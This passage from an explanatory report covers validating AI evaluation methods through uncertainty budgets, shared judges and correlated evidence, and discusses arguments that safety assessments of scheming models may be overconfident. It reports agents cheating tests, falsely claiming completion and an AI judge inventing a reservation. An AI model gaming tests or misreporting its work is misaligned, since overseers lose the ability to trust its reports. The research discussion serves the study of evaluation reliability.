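The organiser should first decide which variation to measure. Teams should all use the same prompts and tools if the aim is to learn whether a written procedure is clear enough for others to follow, and choose their own if the aim is to learn how much results depend on the user's skill. The organiser can run both tests in turn. Suppose the between-team standard deviation is 1 point when everyone follows the same instructions and 5.4 points when teams choose their own prompts. Most of the variation then comes from the prompts, so publishing a standard prompt would make the method more reproducible, though not necessarily more accurate.

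Every laboratory should use the same model, items and scoring. An open model is easier to keep fixed than one that a company hosts and may update. Even with an open model, the organiser must specify the exact version and numerical precision, since the network found that details like these can affect results. The scoring rules should cover unreadable answers, refusals and runs that reach a time limit. The rule for unfinished runs has to be explicit, as the Singaporean and Korean results show.

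A short trial on a few items with obvious answers would catch faults like the one in Singapore's answer extraction before the real test. These items should not count towards the results. Each team then submits its plan, raw outputs and final score by a deadline, before seeing anyone else's. If a team later finds a mistake, the organiser should publish both scores and the reason for the change. The organiser should also ask teams with unremarkable scores to look for mistakes, because otherwise only the outliers get corrected.

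At least some teams should use a method based on a different principle. For the thousand research arguments, three teams might use AI judges with different prompts, a fourth might probe a model's internal activity, and a fifth might rerun the statistical analyses. The organiser should report the scatter among the first three teams' results separately, because it measures how reproducible one method is, which is different from how well different methods agree.

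Nobody can calculate accuracy on the thousand arguments, so the teams would compare the share each flags as flawed. A small *s*_R would mean the method gives similar shares whichever team uses it. In the same round, the teams could measure accuracy on proxy tasks with known answers, which would show whether a team with an unusual share also made unusual errors on those tasks.

### Shared judges and prompt libraries

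When each team chooses its own judge model, the judges' errors add to the scatter between the teams' results. If all the teams use the same judge, its errors become what Thompson calls a common bias and no longer show up in the scatter.

In the earlier example, the between-team variance was 28.7. Suppose differences between judge models account for 20 of this. If all the teams switched to the same judge, the between-team standard deviation would fall from 5.4 points to √8.7, or 2.9. The method would look almost twice as reproducible, although the shared judge might be as inaccurate as any it replaced.

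Baek and colleagues describe an error of this kind. An agent had to summarise reports without revealing sensitive details, but it read only their titles. The judge credited it with handling the details safely. A human annotator pointed out that the agent had never seen the details, so the run had not tested whether it would leave them out. Two institutes using the same judge could both have recorded a success. The model that served as judge also played the user, and in one run it invented a flight reservation with a confirmation number, which the agent accepted.

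A shared prompt library has the same effect. If a popular template contains the question "What is the flaw in this argument?", every team's model may find flaws in sound arguments, and the teams will agree on a flaw rate that is too high.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, offers a simple way to describe this dependence. In a sample of 71 quantitative results about AI progress, 52 came from a single programme run by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Although the sample had 16 sources, its effective number of equally represented sources was only

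1 / Σ*sₖ*² = 1/0.542 ≈ 1.85

where *sₖ* is the share of results from source *k*. If seven of ten teams use one judge and the other three each use a different one, the same formula gives 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or 1.9 judges. Even this is optimistic, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

The teams can check how much the judge affects the results, with little extra work, by storing their models' outputs and having several judges score all of them. With four teams and three judges, this gives twelve average scores. If the scores vary mainly by judge, the organiser should report that variation as part of the uncertainty, even if the teams' results agreed when they all used the same judge. People should also score some of the outputs without seeing any judge's scores, since all three judges may give the same wrong score.

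### Releasing the results for each item

Average scores can hide large disagreements. Suppose two teams each flag 200 of the thousand arguments. If 190 arguments are on both lists, the teams disagree on 20. If only 80 are on both, they disagree on 240, so their error rates add up to at least 24%. The teams would report the same totals in both cases, so readers need the individual verdicts to tell the cases apart.

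Item-level data also make errors easier to trace. The three institutes used output logs to find the cause of their GSM8K differences. Such logs could also resolve contradictions in published reports. In their analysis of the hacking tests, for example, Seah and colleagues find that higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate and had little effect on Model F, but in their concluding summary they attribute the decline to Model F.

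*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should, by default, release data for each test item in a standard format. It introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Each record can hold the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the scores. In an interlaboratory comparison, keeping the original item separate from the input shows whether two teams asked the same question. For agents, the organiser should add the full transcript, the reason the run ended and the version of the judge.

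One objection is that developers may train future models on published items, which would spoil the test for the next round. Another is the work of preparing the data. The paper considers both problems manageable compared with the harm of relying on poorly validated scores. An organiser could reduce the first problem by publishing half the items after the round and keeping the other half for the next. If some arguments are confidential, the organiser could replace their text with code numbers and still publish every team's verdicts. Outsiders could then recalculate the agreement between teams, but they couldn't check whether the arguments were clear. To allow that check, the organiser could show the texts to a few independent reviewers who agree not to share them.

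## Combining the evidence and stating the uncertainty

After these tests, the team still doesn't know how often its method is right about the thousand arguments. To estimate this from the test results, it has to list everything that could make the two differ. Metrologists call such a list an uncertainty budget. According to JCGM, a budget states a measurement's uncertainty, its components, and how the analyst calculated and combined them. It should also give any covariances and show whether the analyst evaluated each component by statistical analysis (type A) or by other means, such as expert judgement (type B).

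### A budget for the running example

In the four-team comparison, which used questions from one domain, the method's mean accuracy was 67% and its reproducibility standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points. Suppose the same teams try the method in four more domains, and the average accuracies in the five domains are 58, 60, 67, 75 and 75%. The mean is still 67%, and the standard deviation between domains is 8 points. Every question has two possible answers, each correct half the time, so guessing would score 50%.

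| Component | Standard uncertainty, in points | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | 2.0 | Repeated runs within each team |
| Differences between teams | 5.4 | Averages of four teams |
| Differences between proxy domains | 8.0 | Averages of five domains |
| Errors in the proxy labels | 2.9 | An audit and a judgement about shared errors |
| Gap between the proxies and the target | Unknown | No available data |

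The first two rows together make up the reproducibility standard deviation. If differences between domains are independent of it, the combined standard uncertainty for one new domain is

√(5.7² + 8²) ≈ 9.8 points

An interval of two standard uncertainties on each side of 67% runs from about 47 to 87%, which includes guessing.

Using the standard error of the mean would give a narrower interval. This error is 8/√5, or 3.6 points, for the five domains and 2.7 points for the four teams. Combining these gives 4.5 points and an interval from 58 to 76%, which excludes chance accuracy. But this interval is for the average accuracy over many similar teams and domains, and the team wants to know about one new domain. With fifty domains, the standard error from domains would fall to about 1.1 points, yet roughly a third of the domains would still be more than 8 points from the average.

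Even the wider interval is slightly too narrow. It leaves out the standard error of the 67% mean, which raises the total standard uncertainty to 10.8 points. Four teams and five domains also give only rough estimates of the spread, so two standard uncertainties cover less than 95% of cases. The Welch–Satterthwaite approximation gives about seven degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.4. The interval then runs from about 41 to 93%.

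The method may still be useful for deciding which arguments to read first, though not for replacing the reviewers. If accuracies are normally distributed with a standard uncertainty of 9.8 points, the method has about a 96% chance of beating guessing in a new domain, but only a 9% chance of exceeding 80% accuracy.

The budget also shows which improvements are worthwhile. Eliminating run-to-run variation would reduce the total only from 9.8 to 9.6 points, while a standard prompt that cut the differences between teams to 1 point would reduce it to 8.3. To reduce the largest component, the team has to find out why accuracy varies between domains. If accuracy depends mostly on argument length, for example, the team can predict it from length and count only the remaining scatter as uncertainty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues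 (2026) use regression models with extra terms for random variation to divide the variance of benchmark results in this way.

### Label errors and the gap to the target

Suppose an audit finds that 5% of the proxy labels are wrong. If the method made the same mistake as the label every time, 5 of its 67 points are shared errors, and its true accuracy is 62%. If it was right every time the label was wrong, its true accuracy is 72%. Treating every value in between as equally plausible gives a standard uncertainty of 10/√12, or 2.9 points. This raises the total uncertainty only from 9.8 to 10.2 points, because the differences between domains are much larger.

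The gap between the proxies and the target is harder to deal with. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). The 8-point spread between domains is relevant to generalized accuracy, but it applies to the thousand arguments only if they are similar enough to the proxies to count as another domain of the same kind. The team has reason to doubt that they are. It chose the proxies because their answers were known, and such questions may be easier.

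Measuring the gap would require correct verdicts on the arguments, so any figure for it is a judgement. Suppose the team thinks accuracy on the arguments is between 0 and 20 points lower than the proxy accuracy. Its estimate then drops to 57%. The gap adds a standard uncertainty of 20/√12, or 5.8 points, which brings the total to 11.8 and gives an interval from about 33 to 81%. The team should report this adjustment separately, so that readers who consider 20 points too optimistic can substitute their own figure. Omitting the adjustment would amount to assuming that the gap is zero.

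The budget also omits any bias shared by all five sets of proxy questions, because a shared bias does not add to the scatter. If every set contained a cue that raised accuracy by 10 points, the whole interval would be 10 points too high. The team can only look for such cues, as in the tests that attached a professor's endorsement to a random answer, and allow for any it may have missed.

### Counting correlated evidence

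The team may also have several results that point the same way. Suppose *n* results are equally good, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *c*. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) / *n*

The average of *k* independent results has variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent results the *n* correlated ones are worth:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

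This formula, which showed that nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, applies equally to benchmarks, experiments or research papers. Ten results with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent results.

| Correlation between errors | Ten results count as | A hundred results count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
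| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when the sources are dependent.

Ignoring the correlation between judges' errors can make a difference appear statistically significant when it is not. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges choose between better and worse answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested each sample for a difference in two ways. One test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, while the other treated each pair as a single observation. For one type of question, 28% of samples showed a significant difference only in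 the test that counted every vote. For two other types, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

More accurate judges still made correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading and five weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority verdict was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the panel of three. The formula for the equivalent number of judges measures how much averaging reduces variance, so the team shouldn't use it to decide which panel is most accurate.

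The formula has other limits. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it applies directly to averages of raw errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. A single average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, concentrating errors in such a group could lower the average correlation while making majority verdicts less reliable.

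A related mistake is to treat all agreement between a model's repeated verdicts on the same answer as dependence, which can make a good judge look bad. An accurate model will accept correct answers and reject wrong ones almost every time, so its verdicts on each answer will agree because they are correct. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the dependence separately for correct and incorrect answers.

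The team can estimate *c* for its judges from their errors on the proxy tasks. For ten studies of one model's honesty, nobody has such a record of errors, so the best the team can do is give the conclusion for several values of *c* and explain which value it finds most plausible.

### The case that safety assessments will be overconfident

Bowkis and colleagues examine a case in which the gap to the target and correlated errors could both do great harm. A leading proposal for aligning very capable AI is to have AI agents do a growing share of the alignment research. The agents and human researchers would produce an overall safety assessment for each new model, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment was good enough, the new model would join the research on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues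 argue that such an assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Researchers cannot measure an advanced model's safety directly, so they have to infer it from proxies.
2. Errors in the evidence are correlated in ways that researchers may not recognise.
3. Training agents to win human approval concentrates their errors where reviewers miss them.
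4. Deploying the model is an unsafe way to find out whether the assessment was right.

The conclusion is that misleading assessments *could* result. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often.

Scientists often rely on proxies, and this need not invalidate their results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes empirical alignment research, such as experiments on how models generalise, from conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy. He thinks people can evaluate the empirical kind much as they evaluate biology or physics. An interpretation of one experiment usually predicts the results of others, so researchers can test it. They can't test conceptual work this way, and people have a much weaker record of judging it by thought and argument alone. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate empirical research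 first and use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research.

Some evidence supports Carlsmith's optimism about problems that researchers can measure. Anthropic reports that its AI agents' best method for reducing deception in a small model outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. However, a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science also needs conceptual progress, so conceptual and empirical research may be hard to separate. Carlsmith himself says that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. His reply gives more reason to trust the individual experiments, but it doesn't resolve the objection by Bowkis and colleagues to inferring safety from them.

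They illustrate the danger of correlated errors with ten papers, each of which provides evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose the probability of scheming is 10% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, together they are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.01%. If they have a correlation of 0.3 and count as 2.7 results, the factor is only about 6.5 and the probability is 1.7%. (The second calculation is exact only for normally distributed errors.)

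The papers might instead all depend on one assumption, such as a theory of how models behave. Suppose the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten results would look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. Under these assumptions, the probability of scheming is about 0.56%, and it could not fall below 0.55% however many more papers relied on the same theory.

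Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks as one way to avoid counting a shared assumption more than once. These are diagrams that show which claims depend on which, with probabilities attached. They can include only assumptions that somebody has noticed. Another proposal is to have an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. People could check these more thoroughly than the original research, and researchers could score them by whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them.

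Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has correlated errors too, but they expect the problem to be worse for AI agents because copies of a model share the same weights and training. The results on AI judges support this premise, although they concern verdicts on test questions, not the conclusions of research papers.

The premise about human approval is partly a prediction, because current models' errors are often easy to catch. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as training removes the ones that reviewers notice. They also expect mistakes that no human researcher would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which might reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

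Carlsmith points out that cheating and flattery make AI less useful for commercial work, so companies have strong reasons to reduce them. He adds that the solutions may arrive too late and mistakes in other fields may matter less. The premise is also weaker if agents learn from the results of experiments instead of reviewers' approval, though the quality of the experiments then limits the quality of their training.

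Researchers can test this premise directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one group have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another group tries to catch them with AI assistance. Researchers could run this exercise before and after training an agent on reviewers' approval. The change in the catch rate would show how much that training had concentrated the errors.

The claim that deployment is unsafe draws on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note Griffin wrote for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. The note describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Experiments in a petri dish are safe, but may not predict what happens in people. A company that wants a more profitable model can try one and measure the profit, and most failures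 will cost only money. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model.

This difference is one of degree, because developers can release a model to a few users or give it limited powers. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise also relies on each model being only a little more capable than the last. But good behaviour under tight restrictions is itself a proxy for behaviour without them. In his replies to comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith accepts that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and he considers it extremely important to restrain the development of more capable AI.

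The argument depends heavily on the lack of safe feedback. If researchers could safely find out whether an assessment was wrong, they could correct the errors described in the other premises, as scientists in most fields eventually do. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to some of the team's thousand arguments than to others. Somebody can usually repeat an experiment on an existing model without danger, but no such check exists for the conclusion that a far more capable model will be safe. For arguments with that conclusion, the team should assume a much larger gap between its proxies and the target.

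### What a validation report should state

No established format exists for reporting these uncertainties. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". A report on the team's method should contain at least the following.

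| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of the target | An argument is flawed if correcting a mistake in it could reverse its conclusion |
| Source of each reference | A proof checker for mathematics, two separate panels for medicine, and inserted errors for programming |
| Where labels entered | The team used mathematics labels to choose the prompt and the alarm threshold, and no labels from the other domains |
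| Range of tasks tested | Five domains, with accuracies from 58 to 75%, all easier for reviewers than the target |
| Dependence between lines of evidence | All four teams used the same AI judge, and two domains share a source of questions |
| What would have counted against the method | Accuracy below 55% in any domain, a limit that the team set before testing |
| How the team will check later outcomes | A named person will compare the method's stored verdicts with new experiments on 50 arguments after one year |

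The team should state the conditions on its main claim. It could write that it expects 67% accuracy in a new domain similar to those tested, with an interval from 47 to 87%, and that these figures don't allow for shared bias or for research arguments being harder than the proxies. A reader who sees only "67% accuracy on five benchmarks" would probably assume the evidence supports a much stronger claim.

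Teams often don't state what result would have counted against the method, which makes a success hard to interpret. Suppose a method finds most of the behaviours planted in a set of models, and the team counts this in its favour. If the team would have dismissed a failure by calling the planted behaviours unrealistic, the success should not count as evidence for the method. Teams also have to set the lowest acceptable score before seeing the results, because a team that has already seen its worst score of 58% can easily decide that anything above 55% is acceptable.

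Later outcomes can be stronger evidence than all the proxies combined, because they measure the target directly. Suppose experiments settle 50 randomly chosen arguments, half of them sound and half flawed, and the method judged 28 of them correctly (56%). The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50), or 7.0 points. Combining this result with the proxy estimate of 67 ± 9.8%, each weighted by its precision, gives about 60 ± 5.7%. The 50 arguments receive about twice the weight of the proxies.

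The team must choose those 50 arguments at random beforehand and pay for the experiments. If it waited for other researchers to refute arguments, it would collect mostly obvious flaws, which its method was most likely to have caught. It should also store the method's verdicts before the experiments begin, so that nobody can revise them after seeing the results.
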